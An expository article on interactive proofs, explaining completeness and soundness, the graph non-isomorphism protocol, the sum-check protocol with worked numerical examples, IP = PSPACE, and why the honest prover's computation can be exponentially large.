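# Interactive proofs and the computational cost of the honest prover

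## What is an interactive proof, and what does it ask of the honest prover?

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a mathematical claim is true. The verifier, which has no reason to trust the prover, flips coins to choose its questions, checks the answers, and then accepts or rejects the claim. The idea dates from 1985 and belongs to computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Cryptographers also use interactive proofs, and they later became the model for debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

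Much of the appeal of interactive proofs is that the verifier has to do very little. But to answer the verifier's questions, an honest prover may have to carry out a computation that no real machine could finish.

### From written proofs to conversations

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of the pairs. Suppose someone claims that a large graph has a round trip that visits every vertex exactly once. Finding such a trip may take a very long time, but once someone writes it down, it serves as an ordinary written proof, which anyone can check by following the trip along the edges.

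Complexity theorists count a computation as fast if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The class NP consists of those where every "yes" answer has a written proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, so the round-trip problem is in NP. The definition does not require such proofs for "no" answers. The obvious way to show that a graph has no round trip is to list every candidate and rule each one out, but the list is usually far too long to read.

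Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, treated NP as one way of communicating a proof. A prover with a great deal of time finds a string and gives it to a verifier, who has little time and checks it. In their view, it did not matter how long the prover computed as long as the verifier's part was easy. Such proofs can be "written down in a book". The three researchers wanted to capture the wider range of proofs that can be "explained in class", where listeners interrupt at the crucial points. A writer has to answer every possible question in advance, while a lecturer only has to answer the questions that come up.

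László Babai independently arrived at a similar idea in the same year, in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*. Babai and Moran (1988) later described it in full as a game between Merlin, a prover with unlimited computing power whom the verifier does not trust, and King Arthur, a verifier with limited time. Merlin sees all of Arthur's coin flips, whereas the verifier of Goldwasser and colleagues may keep its flips secret. Goldwasser and Sipser proved in 1986 that this secrecy does not change which claims are provable, since two extra messages are enough to turn a secret-coin protocol into a public-coin one.

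If the verifier chose its questions by a fixed rule instead of tossing coins, the prover could work out the entire conversation beforehand and give the verifier a transcript to check, which would be an ordinary written proof. A verifier without coins can therefore be convinced only of claims in NP, however many messages they exchange, as Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991) remarked in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*.

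Randomness introduces a small chance of error, which is unusual in a proof. Computer scientists had already accepted such errors in algorithms. The class BPP consists of the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by flipping coins, with a small probability of a wrong answer. Babai and Moran give the example of testing whether a 300-digit number is composite. Each run of the test detects a composite number with probability above one half, so the chance that a composite number goes undetected in a thousand independent runs is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. They thought it much safer to call a number prime after a thousand runs detect nothing than to assert some accepted theorems whose proofs run to thousands of pages.

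### Completeness and soundness

The formal definition fits in a few lines. Let L be the set of true claims of some type, for instance all graphs that have a round trip, and let x be a particular claim of length n. In the version that Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, gives, an interactive proof for L consists of a verifier V, which flips coins and runs in time polynomial in n, and a prover P, such that two conditions hold:

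- Completeness: if x is in L, then V always accepts after talking to P.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, then V rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever strategy the party on the other side follows.

P is the honest prover, which follows the protocol on a true claim, and it appears only in the first condition. The second condition covers every prover, including ones that lie, adapt their lies to the questions, and know exactly how the verifier works. The verifier therefore does not need to know which prover it is interacting with and, as Goldwasser and colleagues put it, has to trust only the randomness of its own coins.

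Repetition quickly reduces an error of 1/2. The verifier runs the protocol k times with fresh coins and accepts only if every run ends in acceptance. A cheating prover passes each run with probability at most 1/2, so it passes all k runs with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. That bound is about one in a million for 20 runs and less than one in 10³⁰ for 100. The honest prover still passes every time, but both it and the verifier must do k times the work.

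Some versions of the definition also let the verifier occasionally reject a true claim. Babai and Moran, for example, only require that Merlin's chance of winning be clearly above one half on true claims and clearly below it on false ones. To reduce these errors, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff recommend taking a majority vote over many runs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), the journal version of the original paper. Because repetition takes little extra computation, the exact constants in the definition hardly matter.

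### An example: two graphs that differ

Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same graph with the vertices relabelled. A written proof that they are isomorphic can just give the relabelling, and the verifier checks that it carries the edges of one graph exactly onto the edges of the other. Proving that two graphs are *not* isomorphic is harder. Two graphs with 20 vertices each allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings, and a proof that ruled them out one by one would be too long for a fast verifier to check. Often a visible difference, such as a different number of edges, is enough, but nobody knows a type of short written proof that works for every non-isomorphic pair.

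Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a short conversation that does. Call the graphs G₀ and G₁. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic, and the two parties proceed as follows:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick G₀ or G₁.
2. It relabels the vertices of the chosen graph at random and sends the shuffled copy, H, to the prover.
3. The prover replies with 0 or 1, naming the graph from which it thinks H came.
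4. The verifier accepts if the reply matches its coin, and rejects otherwise.

For example, G₀ could be a hexagon and G₁ two separate triangles. Both have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has exactly two neighbours, so these counts don't distinguish them. The verifier could also tell graphs this small apart, but they show how the protocol works. When the prover receives H, it follows edges from one vertex to see whether it can reach all the others. If it can, H is a shuffled hexagon. If it can reach only three vertices, including the starting one, H came from the triangles. The prover is always right, so completeness holds.

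The claim is false if, for example, G₀ and G₁ are both hexagons with different labels. There are 60 ways to label a hexagon with six labels, and a random shuffle of either graph produces each of them with the same probability. So whatever H the prover receives, the coin is equally likely to have landed either way. The same holds for any two isomorphic graphs. Some relabelling r turns G₀ into G₁, so applying r and then any shuffle that turns G₁ into H gives a shuffle that turns G₀ into H. This pairs the two sets of shuffles one to one, so H arises from each graph in equally many ways.

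A cheating prover can therefore only guess, and it is right with probability 1/2. More computing power would not help, because H does not contain the information it needs. In the protocol as Goldreich and colleagues wrote it, the verifier sends many shuffled copies at once, each with its own coin flip, and accepts only if every answer is correct. With 20 copies, a cheating prover succeeds about once in a million attempts.

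This protocol depends on keeping the coin flip secret, because a prover who saw the result could repeat it back. Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem guarantees that the same problem also has a public-coin protocol, but that protocol has to work differently.

The honest prover only had to be able to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic. It tests each copy H against G₀, answering 0 if they match and 1 if they do not, so it needs twenty tests for twenty copies. Everything else it does is trivial. Goldreich and colleagues therefore say that the prover may be a polynomial-time machine that makes each test by querying an oracle for graph isomorphism, which is a source of answers that one can query but not inspect.

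A real prover has no oracle and must run an algorithm instead. For a long time the best worst-case bound for graphs with v vertices was roughly exponential in the square root of v. Babai (2015), in *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time*, reduced it to exp((log v)ᶜ) for some constant c, which grows faster than a polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The task usually takes less computation than either bound suggests. According to the introduction to *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026), software such as Brendan McKay's Nauty made the problem easy in practice long before Babai's theorem. The honest prover's work in this interactive proof is therefore usually feasible, even though the claim has no known short written proof.

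### Harder claims

Other claims are much more demanding, and we need two more classes to describe them. The class #P consists of problems of counting the solutions a fast checker would accept, such as the number of round trips in a graph, whereas NP problems involve only deciding whether a solution exists. The class PSPACE consists of the problems an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in n, however long it takes.

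PSPACE is broad because a computer can reuse memory. To count round trips, a program can go through the candidates one at a time, keep a running total and erase each candidate before the next. This uses little memory but takes exponential time. P, NP and BPP all lie inside PSPACE, and a program can compute the answers to #P problems within the same memory limit. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than P, but nobody has proved even that the two differ. If they were equal, a polynomial-time verifier could solve all these problems without a prover.

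Every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, built with a protocol called sum-check. No problem outside PSPACE has one, because a prover never needs more than polynomial memory to find its best reply. The verifier's program is public and its conversations have polynomial length, so the prover can try every possible continuation one at a time, reusing the same memory, though this search can take exponential time. Goldwasser and colleagues credit the observation that polynomial memory is enough to Feldman.

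### Three separate costs

The 1985 definition gives the verifier polynomial time and the prover "infinite power". That phrase covers both the honest prover and the cheating prover, which are very different, and it helps to distinguish three quantities.

The verifier's time is the cost that the definition controls. It must be polynomial in n, and some later protocols cut it much further.

The honest prover's time is the amount of computation it needs to convince the verifier of a true statement. Completeness requires that a successful prover exist but does not limit its running time. In the graph protocol the prover needs only a handful of isomorphism tests, while in other protocols it needs an enormous amount of computation.

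The third quantity is the computing power a cheating prover is allowed. In an interactive proof, this is unlimited, and soundness must still hold.

The last two are easy to confuse because both concern "the prover", but limiting them has opposite effects. Goldreich points out that an upper limit on the honest prover's running time makes a theorem stronger, because the protocol still resists every cheating prover and a modest machine can now carry out the honest side. A limit on the cheating prover makes the theorem weaker, since someone with a bigger computer might fool the verifier. A protocol that is sound only against provers with limited computing power is called an argument system. Early papers on such systems also called them interactive proofs, which Goldreich and colleagues say created "an enormous amount of confusion". Repeating an interactive proof many times in parallel always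 shrinks its error, but Goldreich warns that this sometimes fails for argument systems.

The amount of computation the honest prover needs also depends on what it already knows. The first example in the 1985 paper has the same structure as the graph protocol, with numbers in place of graphs. The claim is that a number x is not a square modulo m, meaning that no perfect square leaves the same remainder as x on division by m. The verifier picks a random r, sends either r² or x·r² (modulo m), and asks which it sent. To answer, the honest prover must tell squares from non-squares modulo m. It can do this quickly if it knows the prime factors of m, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it without them on an ordinary computer. The verifier and the guarantee against cheating provers are the same whether or not the honest prover knows the factors.

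Goldwasser and colleagues defined the class of everything that a prover with infinite power can prove. They also defined a narrower class for provers that run in time T(n), so that one could study the prover's role more closely.

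## How does sum-check convince a verifier of a sum it could never compute?

Sum-check is a protocol for proving that an enormous collection of numbers adds up to a given total. The verifier asks the prover for a series of short polynomials, checks that each is consistent with the one before, and computes a single value itself at the end, without ever doing the addition. The interactive proofs for #P and PSPACE both work this way.

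Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced the technique in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). They write that theorists had previously generally believed that interactive proofs could establish little beyond the claims in NP.

The simplest use of sum-check is to count the solutions of a logical formula. A formula with v true-or-false variables has 2ᵛ assignments, and a solution is an assignment that makes the formula true. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments, far too many for anyone to try. Yet a prover can convince the verifier of the exact number of solutions in 300 short rounds. If the number is zero, the prover has shown that the formula has no solution, and nobody knows short written proofs for claims of this kind in general.

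### Polynomials over a finite field

The protocol does its arithmetic modulo a prime number p, so after every operation the parties keep only the remainder on division by p. If p = 101, then 60 + 50 = 9, because 110 leaves remainder 9. Likewise, −28 is the same as 73, because they differ by 101. Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves remainder 1. The numbers from 0 to 100 with these operations form a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero.

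Sum-check relies on the fact that two different polynomials in one variable over a field, both of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and its roots are exactly the points where the two agree. If a is a root, then X − a divides the difference, and dividing it out lowers the degree by one. This can happen at most d times, so the difference has at most d roots.

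p has to be prime because the argument relies on a product being zero only when one of its factors is zero. Modulo 6, for example, 2 × 3 = 0, and the polynomial X² − X has four roots (0, 1, 3 and 4) although its degree is 2.

Suppose now that a prover sends a polynomial s and claims that it equals another polynomial h, which the verifier cannot compute. If s and h are different, a random point r will almost certainly show the difference, because two different polynomials of low degree differ almost everywhere. The probability that s(r) = h(r) is at most d/p. By contrast, two ordinary tables with a million entries can differ in just one, and a random spot check would nearly always miss it.

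### Turning a formula into a polynomial

To use this fact, the verifier first rewrites the formula as a polynomial that agrees with it on zeros and ones. This step is called arithmetization. It writes 1 for true and 0 for false and then replaces each logical connective with arithmetic, following the rules that Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, set out:

| Formula | Polynomial |
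|---|---|
| x and y | xy |
| not x | 1 − x |
| x or y | 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy |

The rule for "or" follows from the other two, because "x or y" is false exactly when x and y are both false.

Take the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃). The first bracket becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The second becomes 1 − x₂(1 − x₃), or 1 − x₂ + x₂x₃. Multiplying them gives

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₂ + x₂x₃).

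If x₂ is false, x₁ must be true and x₃ can be anything, which gives two solutions. If x₂ is true, x₃ must be true and x₁ can be anything, which gives two more. So g equals 1 on four of the eight assignments and 0 on the other four, and its values sum to 4, the number of solutions.

The same method works for any formula. In a common standard form, a formula consists of m clauses joined by "and", and each clause consists of three variables or negated variables joined by "or". Each clause becomes a polynomial of degree at most 3, so their product has degree at most 3m. The verifier doesn't expand the product, because doing so could produce an enormous number of terms.

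A polynomial can be evaluated at any numbers in the field, not just those that stand for true and false. For example, g(5, 3, 2) = (5 + 3 − 15)(1 − 3 + 6) = −28, which is 73 modulo 101. This value has no meaning in logic, but the verifier can compute it easily and will use it to catch a lying prover. The verifier must be able to read the formula to compute it. Lund and colleagues point out that their theorem does not relativize, meaning it can fail if the claim depends on an oracle that all parties can only query.

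The prime also has to be large enough. Totals of 4 and 105, for example, are equal modulo 101. This isn't a problem here because three variables allow at most eight solutions. For v variables, Arora and Barak let the prover choose a prime larger than 2ᵛ, and the verifier checks that it is prime.

### The protocol

The prover claims that g adds up to K over all assignments of zeros and ones to its v variables. Each round removes one variable from the claim. The first round goes like this:

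1. The prover leaves x₁ open, writes X in its place, and adds up g over all zeros and ones for the other variables. The result is a polynomial h₁(X) in one variable. An honest prover sends h₁. A cheating prover may send something else, so call whatever arrives s₁.
2. The verifier checks that the degree of s₁ is no higher than the degree of x₁ in g, and that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = K. It rejects if either check fails.
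3. The verifier picks a random number r₁ from the field and sends it to the prover.

The correct polynomial must pass the second check, because h₁(0) is the sum over all assignments with x₁ = 0 and h₁(1) is the sum over those with x₁ = 1, so together they add up to the total.

After this round, the prover must defend the new claim that g sums to s₁(r₁) over the remaining variables when x₁ is fixed at r₁. This claim has the same form as the original with one fewer variable, so the two parties repeat the steps for x₂, then x₃, and so on. After v rounds, every variable is fixed at a random value, and the remaining claim is that g has a particular value at a single point. The verifier computes g at that point itself and accepts if the result matches the claim.

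The random number lets the verifier replace its claims about the two halves of the sum, h₁(0) and h₁(1), with a single claim about h₁(r₁). If it checked both halves separately, it would have two claims after the first round, four after the second, and 2ᵛ at the end. Lund and colleagues describe this replacement as reducing the task of checking a low-degree polynomial at two given points to checking it at one new point.

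### An honest prover claims four solutions

For the formula above, the prover claims that K = 4, and the parties work modulo 101.

In round 1, the prover adds up g(X, x₂, x₃) over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. When x₂ = 0, g equals X whatever x₃ is, so these two settings contribute 2X. When x₂ = 1, g equals x₃, so the other two contribute 0 + 1. The prover therefore sends 2X + 1. This polynomial equals 1 at X = 0 and 3 at X = 1, which add up to the required 4. The verifier picks the challenge 5. Since 2 × 5 + 1 = 11, the prover must now show that g(5, x₂, x₃) adds up to 11 over the four settings of x₂ and x₃.

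In round 2, the prover writes Y for x₂. The first bracket of g becomes 5 + Y − 5Y, or 5 − 4Y. The second becomes 1 − Y when x₃ = 0 and 1 when x₃ = 1, which add up to 2 − Y. The prover sends the product (5 − 4Y)(2 − Y) = 4Y² − 13Y + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, which add up to 11. The verifier picks 3, where the polynomial's value is 36 − 39 + 10 = 7.

In round 3, only x₃ is left, and the prover writes Z for it. Since g(5, 3, Z) = (−7)(3Z − 2), the prover sends 14 − 21Z. Its values at 0 and 1 are 14 and −7, which add up to 7. The verifier picks 2 and evaluates the polynomial there, getting 14 − 42 = −28, which is 73 modulo 101.

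The prover's last claim is therefore that g(5, 3, 2) = 73. The verifier puts the three numbers into g, gets 73, and accepts.

### A dishonest prover claims five solutions

Suppose instead that the prover claims K = 5 for the same formula. It can't send the correct polynomial 2X + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send another polynomial of degree at most 1 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 3X + 1.

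The false polynomial 3X + 1 and the correct polynomial 2X + 1 agree only at X = 0. When the verifier picks X = 5, the false polynomial gives 16 instead of 11. The prover must now defend the claim that g(5, x₂, x₃) adds up to 16, which is also false.

In round 2, the prover can send a polynomial of degree 2, which can agree with the correct one at two points. One good choice is −Y² − 3Y + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 6, which add up to 16 as required, and it agrees with the correct polynomial, 4Y² − 13Y + 10, at Y = 0 and Y = 2. If the challenge were 2, both polynomials would give 0, so the next claim would be true and the prover could win by answering honestly from then on. With the challenge 3, however, the false polynomial gives −8 instead of 7.

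In round 3, the prover needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −8, and it sends 14 − 36Z. At the challenge Z = 2, this polynomial equals 14 − 72 = −58, which is 43 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(5, 3, 2) = 73 and rejects because the two values differ.

| Round | Challenge | Honest polynomial | Value | False polynomial | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2X + 1 | 11 | 3X + 1 | 16 |
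| 2 | 3 | 4Y² − 13Y + 10 | 7 | −Y² − 3Y + 10 | −8 (= 93) |
| 3 | 2 | 14 − 21Z | −28 (= 73) | 14 − 36Z | −58 (= 43) |

A cheating prover can arrange for one lucky challenge in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. If it always uses polynomials with the most points of agreement, its chance of success is 1 − (100/101)(99/101)(100/101), or about 3.91%. This is slightly below the general soundness theorem's limit for this example, which is 4/101, or about 3.96%.

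### Why cheating almost always fails

Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the degrees of the variables in g. In Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, the soundness theorem reads as follows: if the claimed total is wrong, the verifier accepts with probability at most

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dᵥ) / p,

whatever the prover does. In the example the degrees are 1, 2 and 1, because x₂ appears in both brackets of g and the other variables appear in only one each.

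To prove the theorem, suppose that the claim at the start of round i is false. Let hᵢ be the polynomial that an honest prover would send. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to the correct total, which differs from the claimed one, so the verifier would reject hᵢ immediately. The prover must therefore send a different polynomial sᵢ. Both polynomials have degree at most dᵢ, so they agree at no more than dᵢ of the p possible challenges. Unless the verifier's random challenge rᵢ is one of those, sᵢ(rᵢ) differs from hᵢ(rᵢ), and the claim at the start of the next round is also false.

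A false claim therefore stays false from round to round unless the prover gets a lucky challenge. If it never gets one, the last claim gives a wrong value for g at a single point, and the verifier finds the error by computing that value. The chance of a lucky challenge in round i is at most dᵢ/p, so the chance of at least one in the whole conversation is at most the sum of these bounds.

The proof assumes nothing about the prover's computing power. An unlimited prover can find the best false polynomial in every round, but it can't make two different polynomials agree at more points than their degrees allow.

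The prover must send its polynomial before it learns the challenge. If the prover in the example knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 58X + 24. The values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 82, which add up to 106, or 5 modulo 101, so the check would succeed. At X = 5 the polynomial equals 314, which is 11 modulo 101, the correct value. The prover could then be honest for the rest of the conversation, and the verifier would accept the false claim that there are five solutions. The verifier can safely reveal its challenge once the polynomial has arrived, so sum-check is a public-coin protocol.

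The verifier must also enforce the degree limit. Over a field with 101 elements, a polynomial of degree up to 100 can take any values. Without the limit, a prover could send one that equals 2X + 1 everywhere except at X = 1, where it equals 4 instead of 3. That polynomial would pass the check for five solutions, and the prover would win on 100 of the 101 possible challenges because the polynomial has the correct value at those points.

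The sum can also run over values other than zero and one. In Goldreich's version, each variable ranges over any chosen set of field elements, and in each round the verifier sums the prover's polynomial over that set. The soundness proof is the same.

The need for exact arithmetic is harder to remove. Computers often use floating-point numbers, which round results, so even an honest prover's totals may not match exactly. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues extend the protocol to claims that a sum is approximately equal to some value. Their verifier allows a chosen error in each round, and soundness weakens gradually as this allowance grows relative to the error in the prover's original claim.

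### How much work the verifier does

In a round where the polynomial has degree d, the prover sends d + 1 coefficients. The polynomial's value at 0 is the constant coefficient, and its value at 1 is the sum of all the coefficients. The verifier adds these two values and compares the result with the claim. It then draws a random challenge and evaluates the polynomial there, which takes d multiplications and d additions. In total, the verifier does d multiplications and 2d + 1 additions in the round.

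In the worked example, the three rounds take 4 multiplications and 11 additions. Computing g(5, 3, 2) takes 3 more multiplications and 4 more additions or subtractions. Trying all eight assignments directly would take 24 multiplications, so for such a small formula the verifier saves very little.

The saving grows very quickly with the number of variables. For a formula with m clauses of three variables each, the degrees add up to at most 3m, so the verifier does at most 3m multiplications over all the rounds. The final evaluation takes two multiplications per clause and m − 1 more to multiply the clauses together. In total, the verifier does fewer than 6m multiplications. With 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, it does fewer than 6,000 multiplications and roughly 10,000 additions, on numbers of a little over 300 bits. The only other work is testing that p is prime. The probability of accepting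 a wrong count is at most 3,000/2³⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻⁸⁶.

The prover's messages are also short. Here they contain at most 3,300 coefficients, although each coefficient in the early rounds summarizes an enormous number of assignments.

### The original protocol and the permanent

Lund and colleagues' original protocol proves the value of the permanent of a matrix. They credit Babai and Fortnow, and also Adi Shamir, with the version that counts solutions to logical formulas. The permanent is computed by choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for all possible choices. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. If an N × N matrix uses ones and zeros to record which of N boys and N girls may be paired, its permanent is the number of ways to pair them all.

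The prover first claims a value for the permanent of the whole matrix. The verifier asks for the permanents of the N smaller matrices formed by deleting the first row and one column, and checks that they combine to give the claimed value. If they do but the original claim was false, at least one of the N new claims must also be false.

The verifier then merges the new claims two at a time. For two matrices C and D, it asks the prover for the polynomial in x that gives the permanent of C + x(D − C). At x = 0 this is the permanent of C, and at x = 1 it is the permanent of D, so the verifier can check the polynomial against both claims. It then picks a random number a and keeps only the claim about the matrix C + a(D − C). If either original claim was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false. When only one claim is left, the verifier breaks it up into claims about smaller matrices again,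 and it continues until a single number remains. The probability that the verifier accepts a false claim is less than N³/p, where the prime p is larger than N factorial.

Many other problems can be reduced to counting. Leslie Valiant had shown that any #P problem can be translated into computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones. Seinosuke Toda had shown that a fast algorithm with access to #P answers can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy consists of questions that can be stated with a fixed number of alternations between "there exists" and "for all", such as whether some opening move wins against every reply. All these problems therefore have interactive proofs.

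### From counting to PSPACE

PSPACE goes further, because it allows the number of alternations to grow with the length of the input. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs, is equal to PSPACE.

One half of the theorem is that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, because polynomial memory is enough to search through all possible conversations. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, finds the best chance any prover has of making the verifier accept by working backwards from the finished conversations, taking the largest value wherever the prover moves next and the weighted average wherever the verifier does.

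The other half requires an interactive proof for every problem in PSPACE. An interactive proof for quantified formulas, which put "for all" or "there is" in front of each variable, is enough, because any PSPACE problem can be translated into such a formula. The translation repeatedly halves the computation. A computation with polynomial memory may run for 2ᵏ steps, where k is polynomial in n. It gets from state A to state B in that time exactly when there is a halfway state M such that, for both of the pairs (A, M) and (M, B), it gets from the first state to the second in half as many steps. Because "for both" covers the two halves, the formula has to describe the shorter computation only once. Each halving adds a modest amount of text, so after k halvings the formula still has polynomial length.

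### Quantifiers as arithmetic

Arithmetization extends to quantifiers. Suppose h(x) is 1 if a condition holds for x and 0 otherwise. "For all x" requires the condition to hold at both 0 and 1, so it becomes the product h(0)h(1). "There is an x" requires it to hold for at least one of them, so by the rule for "or" it becomes 1 − (1 − h(0))(1 − h(1)). Applying these rules to every quantifier, from the innermost outward, gives 1 if the whole formula is true and 0 if it is false.

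If the prover and verifier removed the quantifiers one by one, as in sum-check, the verifier would check products instead of sums, and products raise the degree. If h contains another variable z, then h(0) and h(1) each contain z, and multiplying them doubles the degree of z. The degree of the first variable can double at every later quantifier. After 50 quantifiers, a variable that started with degree 1 could have degree 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, and the verifier would not have time to read the prover's first message.

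Shamir avoided this by restricting the form of the formulas. According to SLMath's *Foundations and Frontiers of Probabilistic Proofs* (2023), his proof uses formulas in which at most one "for all" comes between a variable's introduction and any use of it. Arora and Barak convert arbitrary formulas into this kind of form by copying variables after each "for all", which produces on the order of v² variables. They also write "there is" as a plain sum, which doesn't raise the degree. The total can then be much larger than 1, and the prover has to find a prime that does not divide it.

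Alexander Shen found a simpler method, which Katz follows. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, powers make no difference for zeros and ones, and one can replace x², x³ and every higher power by x. Katz gives the example x₁⁵x₂⁴ + x₁⁶ + x₁⁷x₂, which becomes 2x₁x₂ + x₁. This step is called linearization. For a polynomial q(x), it produces

x·q(1) + (1 − x)·q(0),

which has degree at most 1 and agrees with q at 0 and 1. At other numbers the two usually differ. The prover therefore has to justify each linearization in a round of its own.

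### An example with quantifiers

The statement "for all x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true" is true, because y can always be the opposite of x. The condition "exactly one of x and y is true" becomes the polynomial x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y, or x + y − 2xy. The two terms can simply be added because the two cases can't both occur.

At y = 0 this polynomial equals x, and at y = 1 it equals 1 − x. "There is a y" therefore gives 1 − (1 − x)x = 1 − x + x², which raises the degree of x from 1 to 2. The new polynomial equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so it linearizes to the constant 1. "For all x" then gives 1 × 1 = 1, as it should for a true statement. With the quantifiers in the other order, the statement means that a single y differs from both truth values, which is false. "For all x" then gives y(1 − y), which is 0 at both y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is a y" gives 1 − 1 × 1 =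 0.

To prove the true statement modulo 101, the prover claims that the whole expression equals 1 and removes the steps from the outside in:

1. For "for all x", the prover sends the linearized polynomial, which is the constant 1. The verifier checks that the product of its values at 0 and 1 is 1. It picks x = 5. The new claim is that the linearized polynomial equals 1 at x = 5.
2. For the linearization, the prover sends the polynomial before linearization, q(X) = 1 − X + X². The verifier applies the formula itself: 5 × q(1) + (1 − 5) × q(0) = 5 − 4 = 1, which matches. It then picks a new value for x, say 3, and q(3) = 7. The new claim is that "there is a y" gives 7 when x = 3.
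3. For "there is a y", the prover sends 3 + Y − 6Y, or 3 − 5Y. The values at 0 and 1 are 3 and −2, and 1 − (1 − 3)(1 + 2) = 7, which matches. The verifier picks y = 2, and the polynomial gives −7.

The verifier finally computes x + y − 2xy at x = 3 and y = 2. It gets 5 − 12 = −7 and accepts.

The same soundness argument applies here. In any round where the current claim is false, the correct polynomial fails the check, so a cheating prover has to send a different one and hope that the challenge is a point where the two agree. The three polynomials may have degrees of at most 1, 2 and 1, so the error is again at most 4/101.

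### The size of the full protocol

In the general protocol, linearization follows each quantifier for every variable that is still open, and the original polynomial of the formula goes through it too. Katz counts v rounds for the quantifiers and v(v + 1)/2 for the linearizations. Linearization keeps nearly all the polynomials at degree 2 or below. The only exceptions are the v rounds that deal with the formula itself, where the degree can reach 3m. Adding up the chances of a lucky challenge gives a total error of at most

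(3mv + v²) / p.

The whole expression always equals 0 or 1, so the prime no longer has to exceed the number of assignments. It only needs to be large enough to make this error small.

For a quantified formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the protocol takes 5,150 rounds. With a prime of about 2⁶⁴, the verifier accepts a false statement with probability about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The prover sends at most about 135,000 numbers, and the verifier does fewer than 150,000 multiplications, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second.

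The number of rounds grows with the formula, and there is evidence that some growth is unavoidable. Lund and colleagues note that if the permanent had an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, so a fixed number of alternations would be enough for every problem in it. Most complexity theorists do not expect such a collapse.

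## Why is the honest prover's work so large, and must it be?

The messages in sum-check are short, but the honest prover must add up exponentially many terms to compute them. With a hundred variables, no real machine could do it. Some of this work is unavoidable, because proving an answer never takes much less work than finding it. How much more the prover has to do depends on the problem and the protocol. Researchers have long wondered whether the extra work is necessary for proving that a formula has no solution.

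### Counting the operations

Suppose a polynomial has v variables and degree at most d in each. In round i of sum-check, the earlier challenges have fixed i − 1 variables, one variable is open, and the prover sums over the remaining v − i. Each value of the message polynomial is therefore a sum of 2^(v−i) terms, and d + 1 values determine a polynomial of degree d, so Goldreich counts (d + 1) · 2^(v−i) evaluations in round i. Each round needs half as many evaluations as the one before, so the total is just under (d + 1) · 2ᵛ.

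If the polynomial has degree 1 in every variable, the prover can save work with a table. It lists the polynomial's values at all 2ᵛ assignments of zeros and ones. For the first message, it separately adds up the half of the table where x₁ = 0 and the half where x₁ = 1. When the challenge r arrives, it combines each entry a from the first half with the matching entry b from the second half into (1 − r)a + rb, which is the polynomial's value with x₁ fixed at r. The new table is half as long, and the prover repeats the process for x₂.

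For the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃), the table is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The first half adds up to 1 and the second half to 3, which are the values of the first message, 2X + 1, at 0 and 1. With the challenge 5, the new table is 5, 5, 0, 1. Its entries add up to 11, the total the prover had to defend in the second round.

The tables have 2ᵛ + 2^(v−1) + … + 2 = 2^(v+1) − 2 entries over the whole protocol. If handling an entry counts as one operation, the honest prover does about 2^(v+1) operations. The table below compares this with the most work the verifier might do for a formula with four clauses per variable.

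| Variables | Clauses | Verifier's operations | Prover's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 2,600 | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 400 | 6,500 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion entries per second, the prover would finish the smaller case in about 37 minutes, although the first table would need nearly 9 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. Even at a billion billion entries per second, the larger case would take about 80,000 years. Each additional variable adds 65 operations to the verifier's work and doubles the prover's.

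These figures are too low for most formulas. A variable that appears in twelve clauses can have degree 12. The prover then needs thirteen values for its message, and it cannot compute them from only a table of values at zeros and ones. With 400 clauses, evaluating the polynomial directly at one point takes up to 1,199 multiplications.

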